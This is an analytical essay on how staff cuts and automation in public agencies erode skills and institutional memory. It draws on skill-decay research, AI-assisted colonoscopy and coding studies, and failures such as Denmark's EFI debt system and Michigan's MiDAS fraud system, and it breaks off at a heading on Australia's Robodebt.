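By April 2026, GSA described the purpose differently. Its deputy head, Michael Lynch, said the agency wanted to automate one million hours of work and had identified about 400,000 of them. He said the aim was to "not replace people" but to move them to more valuable tasks, which would help with "some of the workforce challenges we've had" (Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks 'million hours challenge,' scaling agency AI efforts* (2026)).

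A full-time job is about 2,080 hours a year, so if GSA's target of automating a million hours of work is annual, meeting it would replace the work of some 480 people. GSA lost about 3,000 people in 2025. Automation would therefore cover roughly a sixth of the loss, and GSA would have to drop the rest of the work, spread it over the remaining staff or contract it out.

GSA's planning documents also describe more automation alongside staffing cuts. Its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* counts 49% of operational processes as effectively automated in fiscal year 2025 and sets targets of 60% for 2026 and 70% for 2027. The plan also lists a shortage of contracting staff as a major management problem. GSA's budget request, the *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Justification*, describes staffing cuts and, "simultaneously", a redesign of business processes with the help of AI. GSA has since published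 a handbook to help other agencies automate repetitive tasks, drawing on work at GSA, NASA and the Department of Education, which lost 43% of its staff in 2025.

Other agencies have turned to AI for similar reasons. OPM's budget proposal for 2027 calls for more AI to help offset its smaller workforce, MeriTalk reports. Agencies across the government listed 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, almost 70% more than in 2024 and over six times as many as in 2023, according to *The government's AI efficiency numbers look good. That should worry you*, a FedScoop opinion piece by the entrepreneur Jonathan Aberman. He argues that leaders with fewer staff have an incentive to let AI do more than it is ready for. This can't be confirmed from the counts, because a tool that summarises documents for a few analysts and a system that screens millions of claims each count as one use.

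According to one official, staff cuts now limit how closely people can supervise AI. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called it "untenable" to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who reviews what an AI system does. He said "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The department had lost 21% of its staff in 2025.

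Rojas would give AI agents minimal privileges and let them work without a person only where an agency had good risk management, a well-analysed network and continuous monitoring. He was speaking as a security specialist, so his remark may not describe how the department decides farm payments or inspects food. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping humans in the loop. But Rojas's reasoning could apply to any short-staffed office. Reviewing a machine's work takes time, so an office that has lost staff may stop doing it, and its officials would then lose one of their few remaining chances to practise judgment.

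In the United States, the cuts mostly came before the AI, which counts against the simple version of the claim that automation removes trained people. But the order may matter less to a later reformer than whether the posts ever reopen. Normally, when an agency cuts too deeply, queues grow and people complain until it hires again. The tax service, for example, lost 4,566 customer service representatives to deferred resignation and then got permission to replace many of them. If AI had kept the telephone queues short, the agency would have had much less reason to ask for that permission.

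Automation could in this way make a political cut permanent even though it didn't cause the cut. The idea is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by comparing the official hiring data with agencies' lists of AI uses, to see whether posts reopen less often in occupations where AI has taken over much of the work. They would have to allow for the administration's preferences, since the administration may refuse to refill a post for reasons unrelated to software.

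### Vendors and new posts

GSA has also made it easier for agencies to depend on AI companies. Through its OneGov programme, it has negotiated more than two dozen discounted deals with software firms, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some were fairly short-term, but Lynch expects them to develop into longer arrangements. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told IT Brew that the contracts could help agencies that have been short of staff for years, but she questioned whether the employees who do the work have had a say in how vendors build the tools.

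An agency is probably more likely to lose expertise to a vendor that builds a system around the agency's rules and maintains it for years than to one that sells it a chatbot. Agencies that use GSA's own platform, USAi, can switch between models from several companies. Supervising a contract for a custom system takes officials who understand both the work and the contract, and GSA is already short of contracting staff.

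AI has also created some work. GSA set up an office to monitor vendors' performance under OneGov, and it wants every employee to complete AI training. Its AI safety team is developing measures against the risk that AI reviewers of procurement documents will favour AI-written text. The Library of Congress has an "AI ops" role for the operational work behind its AI projects, and its staff propose more experiments than it can support, Will reports. At the State Department, an official estimates that a chatbot saves an average of about two hours per person a week, which is useful but too little to eliminate many jobs.

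With these new roles, total employment may fall less than the number of automated tasks suggests, but the roles may not preserve the old skills. Someone who keeps a benefits system running may never have decided a benefits claim, and a reforming government would need people with that experience.

### Courts and police

A fall in staff can easily be mistaken for a result of automation when the two happen at around the same time. The number of judges in China had dropped from about 212,000 to about 120,000 by 2017 because a reform made judges compete for a limited number of posts. Many of those who missed out stayed on as assistants. The reform was separate from the Supreme People's Court's promotion of "smart courts", which began in the mid-2010s and included online filing, automatic transcripts, searches for similar cases and software that drafts routine documents.

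The caseload of China's courts grew from roughly 26 million cases in 2017 to more than 45 million in 2023. Xu Jianfeng, who headed the Supreme People's Court's information centre, claimed in 2022 that smart courts had reduced judges' average workload by more than a third, though his position gave him a reason to present the project favourably. If he was even partly right, the software may have affected staffing mainly by reducing the number of new judges the courts needed to hire, while sitting judges kept their jobs.

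The courts service in England and Wales expected digital reform to help it employ 5,000 fewer full-time staff by March 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Early Progress in Transforming Courts and Tribunals* (2018). This was a target, not evidence that technology removed 5,000 people. The pandemic later created a large backlog of cases, the service announced in 2020 that it would recruit 1,600 extra people, and the reform programme did not end until March 2025. More recent AI plans have come alongside recruitment. In February 2025, the government promised at least 1,300 more trainee probation officers, who supervise offenders in the community, and new technology to reduce their paperwork. This approach keeps junior posts open while automating some of the routine work.

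Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 sets aside 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) and aims to automate all government processes. The emirate forecast that the strategy would create more than 5,000 jobs, but many of these may go to engineers rather than officials. Since 2017, neighbouring Dubai has had police stations without officers at the counter, where people can report crimes and request documents through a screen. These stations don't need desk officers, but the force may have moved its officers elsewhere.

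American police forces have begun to use AI to write reports. In 2024 the police equipment company Axon launched Draft One, which uses the audio from an officer's body camera to draft a report that the officer then corrects. *No Man's Hand* (Adams et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial of AI report writing with 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Across 755 reports, officers who used the tool finished no faster than those who did not. One trial of an early version in one department cannot settle how much time such tools will save. But on this evidence, a police chief who cut posts because of the promised savings would have had fewer officers and no time saved on reports.

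The more likely effect is on how new officers learn. Oklahoma City's police at first used Draft One only for minor incidents that led to no arrest, a sensible precaution because a mistake in such a report does less harm. For the same reason, those reports are good practice for recruits.

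## How skills and institutional memory fade when people stop doing the work

A police recruit who starts out with a report-writing tool may never learn to write a good report. Her sergeant learned years ago, but he could lose the skill if the tool writes his reports for long enough. Their department may also lose unwritten habits, such as how its desk officers and detectives hand cases to each other.

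### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches it. Engineers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to the operator. She also has to take over when the computer fails, and because something has usually gone wrong by then, she needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

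Operators lose skill when they stop controlling a process by hand. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched a screen for a long time may perform like a beginner again. When a reading looks odd, that operator can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or she has misjudged her own correction.

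Knowledge of how a plant behaves fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators build this knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, so lectures are a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

The same could happen in a benefits office where software decides 95% of claims and passes the rest to caseworkers. Caseworkers who used to handle every claim have read thousands of ordinary letters from landlords and may notice when one is strange. Their successors see only the strange letters, so they have little basis for comparison.

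Some of Bainbridge's argument applies poorly to office work. A plant operator may have seconds to react, whereas a caseworker usually has days and can ask a colleague or look up the rule. Losing quick, precise control therefore matters less in an office than losing knowledge. The paper also relies on reasoning and other people's studies, with no experiment of its own.

Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never intervene.

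### How much people forget

Psychologists usually measure forgetting by teaching people a task, keeping them away from it for a while and testing them again. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 such results. The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary between people. By convention, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations is large.

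What people forgot depended on the task:

| Type of task | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | 1.15 |
| Physical | 0.75 |
| Judged on accuracy | 1.00 |
| Judged on speed | 0.32 |

Auditing is cognitive work that requires accuracy, so on this evidence it is among the skills that fade most. People also did much worse when they were retested under different conditions, although only four results covered this. A retired auditor who returned to new forms and software might have the same difficulty.

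The evidence on timing is weaker. The abstract reports a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice, but the detailed results show about 1.3, based on only three data points. With a loss of 1.3, the average person would score lower than about 90% of the group did right after training.

The losses also don't grow steadily with time. They average about 1.0 after gaps of one to seven days, 1.5 in the second week, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.0 after six months to a year. People don't regain a skill by not using it, so the pattern is probably uneven because different studies tested different tasks.

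Most of the experiments are weak evidence about veterans, because about 88% of the results came from laboratories, where people typically learned a task shortly before they stopped doing it. An auditor with twenty years' experience has practised far beyond basic competence. Earlier reviews found that such extra practice, which psychologists call overlearning, was the best protection against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but few of the studies they reviewed reported how much extra practice people had.

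Later work leaves the size of the loss uncertain. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results, found an average loss of only 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which covers 1,344 results on skills that involve movement, notes that earlier reviews included a modest number of studies, most with short gaps. The research gives good reason to expect unused skills to fade, but it doesn't show how much an experienced official would remember after ten years.

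### Doctors who used AI

The best-known evidence that AI can reduce experts' skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors could use it on some dates but not others.

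The researchers looked only at examinations without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

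The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so another change over those months could explain part of the drop. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

These doctors also probably had not forgotten how to do the job. Each of the 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, they had 27.6 years' experience on average, and they were still doing many examinations without AI. A change in attention seems more likely. A doctor who gets used to software that draws a box around suspicious spots may search the screen less carefully when the software is off.

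A Norwegian trial suggests that any such effect may disappear. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
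|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study measured doctors while they were still using AI on other days, so deskilling could be real but temporary.

The trial was not large enough to rule out a modest lasting loss, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the final phase. Those doctors also had well over a year's more experience by then and might have been expected to improve, so a flat result could hide some deskilling. However, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection rates without AI held up after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls it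 a reassuring signal.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) classed the Polish result as a "signal", a label for findings from single studies or from designs that leave room for other explanations. That seems fair. For a reforming government, a temporary loss of attention would be much less serious than lost knowledge, because attention might recover soon after the software was removed. But all of these doctors kept examining patients, and none of the studies tested what happens to people who watch a machine do the whole job for ten years.

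### Beginners who learn with AI

Beginners may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior software developers had to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Only half could use an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme released the study. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that could have been chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails. People who supervise AI-written code need that skill, much as auditors need to be able to spot problems in accounts.

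*Opinionated Read*, a commentary, quotes the study's finding that three of six patterns of AI use preserved learning because people stayed mentally engaged. Developers who handed the whole task to the AI gained some speed but learned less about the library. Shen and Tamkin, quoted in Glessmer (2026), suggest that time pressure could push junior staff in other professions to rely on AI in the same way. A short-staffed benefits office would be an obvious place to check for this.

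The experiment gives good evidence that beginners can finish a task with AI and understand less of what they have done. It doesn't prove that AI makes people slower and dumber, as some readers concluded, and Goedecke questions that reading in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. The experiment measured what people had learned about one library soon after they first used it, and the AI group might have caught up with more practice.

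Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website over a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Some went on to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with these contests admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead. Yao did not assign how people used AI, so the more able programmers may simply have chosen better habits.

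Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of caseworkers, judges or police officers. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes what is probably the closest case, an accounting firm that had relied on software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants had trouble doing the work themselves. This is one firm and one kind of task, but accounting is much closer to tax administration than colonoscopy is.

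### The forgetting equation

Economists often describe organisational forgetting with a simple equation:

$K(t) = \lambda K(t-1) + q(t)$

Here $K(t)$ is the organisation's accumulated know-how in month $t$, $q(t)$ is its output that month, and $\lambda$ is the share of its know-how it keeps from one month to the next. If $\lambda$ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing, and its know-how is its total output to date. If $\lambda$ is below 1, old experience counts for less than recent experience.

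When production stops, $q$ is zero and know-how shrinks by the same proportion every month. It halves every $\ln(0.5)/\ln(\lambda)$ months. With $\lambda = 0.75$, it halves every 2.4 months and 3% remains after a year. With $\lambda = 0.96$, it halves every 17 months and 61% remains after a year.

Both values come from research on manufacturing. Researchers cannot observe know-how directly, so they infer it from the labour hours each unit takes. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. The yards became much faster with practice, but recent output predicted their speed far better than total output did. Estimates of $\lambda$ centred on about 0.75 a month.

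Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found a slower loss of know-how in Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner. When production fell sharply in the second half of the 1970s, each aircraft took more labour, even though the company had more total experience than ever. Benkard's estimates imply that Lockheed lost about 39% of its know-how each year, or roughly 4% a month.

Thompson (2007) re-examined the shipyards in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and estimated that they lost roughly 4% to 6% of their know-how a month, far below the earlier estimate of 25%. This is close to Benkard's result from a different industry and period, so about 0.95 is a more credible starting point than 0.75 for $\lambda$, the share of know-how retained each month. Even at the slower rate, an organisation that stopped production would lose about half its know-how in little more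 than a year.

In an automated office, $q$ should count only the cases that people decide. A tax office whose software processes ten million returns a year has a $q$ of zero if no official assesses any of them. If $\lambda$ is 0.96, the office keeps about 9% of its human know-how after five years and less than 1% after ten.

Those figures exaggerate the fall in performance, because each additional year of experience helps less than the one before. In many industries, each doubling of experience cuts the labour per unit by about 20%. If the same were true of the tax office, its staff would take 2.2 times as long over each case after five years without practice, and 4.8 times as long after ten. The office would be slow and expensive but could still function.

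If officials kept deciding a tenth of the cases by hand, the office's know-how would eventually settle at a tenth of its old level. Each case would then take about 2.1 times as long as it used to, no matter how much longer the automation lasted. Under these assumptions, a small amount of manual work makes little difference in the short run but a large difference over decades.

At the faster rate, $\lambda = 0.75$, the equation predicts that five years without practice would make each case take about 260 times as long. No real office would be that slow, if only because new staff can read the law and use common sense. The equation also predicts only how long a case takes, not how well it is done, and a bad audit may take fewer hours than a good one.

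### Where an office keeps its memory

Automation affects an office's people, files, routines and software differently.

People hold most of the tacit knowledge, and they take it with them when they leave. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied an extreme case in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers they interviewed at American weapons laboratories said they could not tell from calculations alone whether a design would work. The designers relied on judgment, which newcomers took years to acquire by working with experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense become uninvented. Even with the documents, a later team would have to rediscover part of the knowledge.

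They supported this with evidence from the early weapons programmes. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test their copy until 1949. British scientists had worked on the American project, yet Britain took more than five years from its decision to build a bomb to its first test. These delays are imperfect evidence, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A tax office does not face that obstacle, but an auditor who has only the manual is in a similar position to the later weapons team. The manual lists what a valid invoice must contain but may not help her recognise a fake one.

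Files can outlast the staff who wrote them, provided that someone can still find and open them, but automation may change what new files record. A caseworker who doubts a claim might write that the applicant gave two different dates for moving in, while software might record only a risk score of 0.83 and the data that produced it. An automated office's archive can therefore grow every day while becoming less useful for teaching people how to judge a claim.

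Routines are the habits that coordinate people's work. For example, a payments clerk may always show large refunds to a colleague before releasing them. If everybody in the office knows about this habit, they may never have written it down. When software takes over the payments, the habit disappears even if both clerks keep their jobs, and a later manager may not know it existed.

Software stores rules exactly and does not become less accurate through disuse. But it usually doesn't record why the rules exist, and an office may no longer employ anyone who understands the code, especially if a vendor wrote it. In April 2020, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The pandemic had caused a surge in unemployment claims, which the state processed on old COBOL systems.

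Public bodies may have become worse at keeping institutional memory even without AI. Christopher Pollitt, a scholar of public management, argued in *Institutional Amnesia* (2000) that they were forgetting more even though computers had made information much cheaper to store. He blamed repeated reorganisation, faster staff turnover and changes in record-keeping. In *Bureaucracies Remember, Post-Bureaucratic Organizations Forget?* (2009), he suggested that traditional bureaucracies remembered better because they kept career staff and orderly files for decades.

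Pollitt relied mainly on examples and did not measure a rate of forgetting, so his work doesn't provide a value of $\lambda$ for a ministry. It does give a reason not to blame automation for every gap in an office's memory. A benefits agency that has merged twice and changed its filing system three times may have lost the knowledge of how it used to handle appeals long before it bought any AI.

### From shipyards and clinics to public offices

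The wartime shipyards had to hire large numbers of people who had never built a ship, and many workers soon left. A court registry where clerks stay for thirty years should lose know-how more slowly. In the earlier example of a hiring freeze, an office loses 6% of its staff each year. If the remaining staff forgot nothing, the office's know-how would halve in about 11 years, compared with 17 months under Benkard's estimate.

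Eleven years is probably too optimistic for an automated office, because the staff who stay are also out of practice and the law changes. An official might remember perfectly how to assess a housing claim, but under rules that parliament replaced six years ago. She would still know how to interview a claimant or weigh conflicting documents, so changes in the law should damage knowledge of rules more than judgment.

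Veterans who have forgotten a task usually relearn it faster than beginners learn it. Former officials could therefore be valuable even if they did badly on their first day back. But people who never learned to work without AI, a problem raised by Shen and Tamkin's experiment with developers, have nothing to relearn. An automated office could employ people from both groups with the same job title and years of service.

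A reforming government that takes office five years after automation would find 73% of the old know-how left if the 11-year half-life is right, but only 9% if the 17-month one is. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth for a tax office, a court or a police force.

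## Automated agencies that had to return to manual work

Some public agencies have had to take work back from software that failed, and their experience gives some idea of how much their staff could still do. Denmark's debt collection agency is the closest to a natural experiment, because official figures cover both the number of collectors and the debts they were trying to collect, before and after the failure.

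### Denmark's debt collectors

In 2005, Denmark merged its municipal and state tax offices into one authority, SKAT, which also took over the collection of all overdue debts to the public sector. SKAT was supposed to cut its wage bill by 35% by 2012 without doing less work, mostly through new software, according to *Beretning om Skatteministeriets økonomistyring* (2015), a report by the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen. The new debt collection system, EFI, was supposed to automate the steps of collecting every kind of debt. Work on it began in 2006 and ran years late.

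In June 2013, three months before the launch, the tax minister, Holger K. Nielsen, appeared before parliament's tax committee. According to the tax ministry's speaking notes for him (Skatteministeriet, *Samråd i Skatteudvalget den 6. juni 2013 vedrørende ressourceforbruget i SKAT generelt*, 2013), EFI would free an extraordinary number of staff-years (one staff-year is one person working full time for a year), and those people would be hard to move to other tasks because they had the wrong skills. The notes mention possible dismissals only in a heading in the margin, so he may not have raised them aloud.

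EFI went live in stages from September 2013. SKAT knew beforehand that errors in its old records, such as wrong debt expiry dates, would carry over into the new system. It had not worked out how many people it would need to do manually what EFI could not yet do. A year later, SKAT assigned 80% of its collection resources to fixing the problems for the rest of 2014, leaving 20% for collecting debts (Rigsrevisionen, *Report on SKAT's management of arrears*, 2014).

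On 8 September 2015, SKAT, the Danish tax authority, suspended all automatic debt collection because the government's legal adviser had concluded that some of it was unlawful. Consultants then found that EFI, the collection system, had so many faults that it would be extremely difficult to repair, and the government decided to abandon it. Skatteministeriet's *SKAT ud af krisen* (2015), the government's rescue plan, set up a temporary unit to collect debts largely by hand until a new system was ready in 2019.

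SKAT could not simply switch EFI off, because its caseworkers still used it for the remaining manual collection. They also faced 20.5 million separate claims, including 7.5 million for which only a manual review could establish whether the debt was still legally valid. At 20 claims a day each, 1,200 caseworkers would need about 17 months to review those 7.5 million claims and would collect nothing in the meantime. The government concluded that reviewing every claim was impractical and proposed writing off some of them in blocks.

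### Fewer collectors and more debt

In 2017, the new tax minister, Karsten Lauritzen, gave parliament SKAT's count of its debt collection staff. The figures come from Lauritzen and Dirks (2017), in *Endeligt svar på spørgsmål 315*:

| Year | Staff-years in debt collection |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,111 |
| 2012 | 1,058 |
| 2013 | 1,039 |
| 2014 | 938 |
| 2015 | 886 |
| 2016 | 926 |
| 2017 (January to April) | 1,050 |

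SKAT reorganised several times in these years, so the figures are not fully comparable. The auditors' figure of 1,200 staff-years for 2014 is based on a different count, so it does not contradict the 938 in the table.

Collection lost 225 staff-years between 2011 and 2015, about two-thirds of them after 2013, while EFI was failing. SKAT also moved money out of collection. Its reported spending there fell from 563 million kroner in 2011 to 306 million in 2013, then rose to 356 million in 2014. The ministry objected that accounting changes exaggerated the fall, and Rigsrevisionen accepted that nobody could calculate the real fall precisely.

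Unpaid debts had been growing long before EFI. They rose from 56.0 billion kroner at the end of 2006 to 80.4 billion at the end of 2012, in 2015 prices, according to Skatteministeriet's *Redegørelse om Ét Fælles Inddrivelsessystem* (2015). The ministry changed its method at the launch, mainly by leaving out debts that taxpayers were disputing, so the new series starts lower. It rises from 65.2 billion at the end of 2013 to 71.9 billion in June 2015. The debts grew about 6% a year before the launch and just under 7% a year after it.

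The sharper change came when automatic collection stopped. SKAT's monthly collections fell from 450 to 500 million kroner to about 110 million, according to Skatteministeriet's 2016 briefing, *Teknisk gennemgang af investeringsplanen*. Debts reached about 93 billion kroner in 2016, up from 74.2 billion in August 2015, though the ministry had thought in 2015 that less than half of the total was realistically collectable.

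These figures don't show what would have happened without EFI. When a member of parliament asked for an estimate, Lauritzen replied that nobody could isolate the system's effect because too many other things influence how debts build up and get paid, but he accepted that launching a faulty EFI had affected the size of the debts and the quality of the records (Lauritzen and Monefeldt (2015), in *Endeligt svar på spørgsmål 131*).

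### A target that SKAT met

While tax debts grew, SKAT was meeting one of its main targets. In 2011, it had missed a target for the size of tax arrears by a wide margin. The following year, the ministry dropped that target and included arrears in a broader measure, the "tax gap", which is roughly the difference between what taxpayers owed and what they paid. The target was a gap of no more than 2%, and SKAT reported 1.6%, 1.2% and 1.7% for 2012 to 2014. Rigsrevisionen pointed out in 2014 that SKAT could meet this target even as arrears rose.

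SKAT's results for other kinds of debt still showed the failure. In 2014, it aimed to clear an amount equal to 110% of the new debt that came in, but it cleared 53%. Even that figure may overstate its performance, because debts it wrote off counted as cleared. Broad targets are only one reason a loss can go unnoticed. Here the auditors did notice, but SKAT kept EFI running for nine months after their report on arrears.

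### How much the lost staff mattered

The government blamed the collapse mainly on the software and the data. EFI was too complex, it had inherited bad records, and the law on debt collection was too complicated to automate fully. These faults led to the unlawful collection, which made the shutdown urgent. Management failed too. Outside advisers and suppliers had warned SKAT's IT department about EFI's readiness, but the department did not pass the warnings on to SKAT's director.

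Skatteministeriet treated the loss of staff as a background cause. SKAT hired very few people between 2005 and 2013 and made many of its savings by not replacing experienced employees who left. The ministry considered this one reason SKAT lacked specialists in tax law, IT, statistics and economics. It also found that suppliers, rather than SKAT, held much of the knowledge of how data and procedures fitted together in SKAT's nearly 200 IT systems.

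By 2016, the ministry had concluded that it had to rebuild large parts of the tax service from scratch. It listed five basic problems: outdated IT, inadequate data, a failure to secure the right skills, weak controls and ineffective financial management. It did not estimate how much each contributed. Justitsministeriet's *Kommissorium for en undersøgelseskommission om SKAT*, which sets the terms of a later inquiry, likewise covers EFI, the merger and the efficiency cuts together.

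The official sources support the fairly modest claim that losing staff made the failure more likely and the recovery harder, by an amount that nobody has measured. Most of the missing specialists were people who could have specified, tested and supervised a system like EFI, rather than debt collectors. The rescue plan contains no indication that the collectors had forgotten how to work by hand, which would have been surprising after only two years.

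SKAT's property valuation department is a clearer example of staff cuts made before the software existed. When the work moved from the municipalities to the state in 2003, the government cut the staff to about 150 because it had decided to develop a new system, which was never built. The department coped partly by postponing work, and by late 2014 it was short of about 73 full-time employees, Rigsrevisionen found. In 2015, SKAT transferred 65 staff-years to the department from elsewhere and recruited another 32.

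The savings meant to justify such cuts often did not appear. By the end of 2014, SKAT had saved 190 of the 905 staff-years it expected from its whole modernisation programme, according to Rigsrevisionen's *Report on SKAT's (the Danish customs and tax administration) system modernization project* (2015). EFI alone was meant to save 315 staff-years. The auditors also criticised SKAT for lacking satisfactory disaster recovery plans for EFI.

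### Denmark's recovery

The first step in rebuilding was to cancel cuts that SKAT had planned. This provided 315 of the 350 extra staff-years promised to debt collection in the 2015 plan, the same number that SKAT had expected to save through EFI. By early 2017, collection had regained about three-quarters of the staff-years it had lost since 2011.

A much bigger expansion came after July 2018, when the government replaced SKAT with seven specialised agencies. One of them, Gældsstyrelsen, took over debt collection and aimed to have 1,500 employees by 2020. Its *Årsberetning 2018* reports that almost 700 people joined that year, and that recruiting and training them took up a large part of its resources. The agency still collected 7.15 billion kroner, or about 600 million a month. That was well above the level before the shutdown, but collection had already averaged about 560 million a month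 in 2017.

By that measure, Denmark recovered in roughly two years. But the agency had not yet regained the power to deduct debts from wages automatically. It raised the money partly by withholding payments the state owed debtors and by concentrating on companies, where results came quickly.

Work that required careful judgment went more slowly. Gældsstyrelsen had to reopen about 19,500 cases in which EFI might have collected money unlawfully. It had expected to finish them by March 2019 with 135 staff-years, but underestimated how complicated they were. By the end of 2018, it had increased staffing to about 160 staff-years and finished 27% of the cases, against a target of 75%. The agency also reduced its workload by giving up claims. In 2017, parliament agreed to write off many old debts of doubtful validity, but another 2.2 million debts still needed manual checks.

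Cleaning up the records will take longest. At the end of 2024, 9.6 million claims were still not ready for collection, and Gældsstyrelsen expected to finish the work in 2030, fifteen years after the shutdown (Gældsstyrelsen's *Årsrapport 2024* (2025)). Debtors suffer too, because some cannot pay off these debts even if they want to (Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Gældsstyrelsens vejledning om muligheder for at afhjælpe udfordringer forbundet med uafklaret gæld* (2025), an investigation by the parliamentary ombudsman).

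Denmark's return to manual debt collection was temporary. In 2024, Gældsstyrelsen had 1,560 staff-years, about 40% more than SKAT had for debt collection in 2011, but it also had a new system that deducted money from the wages of some 340,000 people. Together they brought in 15.3 billion kroner that year, up from 11 billion in 2019 after adjusting for economic growth, according to Gældsstyrelsen's *15,3 milliarder kr. inddrevet i 2024* (2025). In mid-2025, about 500,000 citizens still owed the public sector around 108 billion kroner (Gældsstyrelsen, 2026).

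In November 2025, Denmark's Debt Collection Agency announced that it would dismiss 100 to 110 of its roughly 1,530 employees because of a plan to reduce administrative spending across the state (Eurofound, *Debt Collection Agency, Internal restructuring in Denmark*, 2025).

The same month, Rigsrevisionen's *The Ministry of Taxation's efforts to prevent companies from going bankrupt* (2025) criticised the agency for acting too slowly against companies that later went bankrupt. About 4,400 such companies had owed enough to reach the agency's threshold for action, and in about 45% of these cases it had not started collecting within two months. The report's published conclusion does not attribute the delays to a lack of staff, so there is little reason to attribute them to EFI. Even so, the revenue figures do not prove that the agency has fully recovered.

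### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When an employer's records did not match a claimant's, MiDAS could send the claimant an online questionnaire and treat a missing or unsatisfactory answer as fraud. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect from wages and tax refunds. In some cases, MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, so someone who lost a job halfway through seemed to have worked while claiming benefits.

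The agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people by August 2015, when it went back to having employees make fraud determinations. Its own later review found that about 85% of the determinations MiDAS made alone were wrong, as were about 44% of those involving an employee. The employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped. But an error rate of 44% suggests that many employees were not checking the accusations properly, or had too little information or time to do so.

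Press accounts say the agency shed about 400 people, roughly a third of its staff, around the time MiDAS launched. That figure is unaudited, and MiDAS was not the only possible cause. Federal funding for state unemployment offices depends largely on their workload, and claims were falling as the economy recovered from the recession. The reported cuts would help explain why so few people inside the agency caught the errors, but they don't show that the remaining employees had lost the skill to do so.

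Most of the people who exposed the problem worked outside the agency. Claimants appealed, and lawyers and a University of Michigan law clinic noticed the same strange accusations in case after case. In April 2015, claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court, and the automatic determinations stopped about four months later. The agency could return to human decisions quickly because some of its employees had been handling fraud cases all along.

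Compensation took much longer. The agency finished reviewing the old cases in 2017 and refunded money to people it had wrongly accused. Those who wanted damages had to wait until 2022, when the Michigan Supreme Court allowed their claims to proceed and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### Australia's Robodebt

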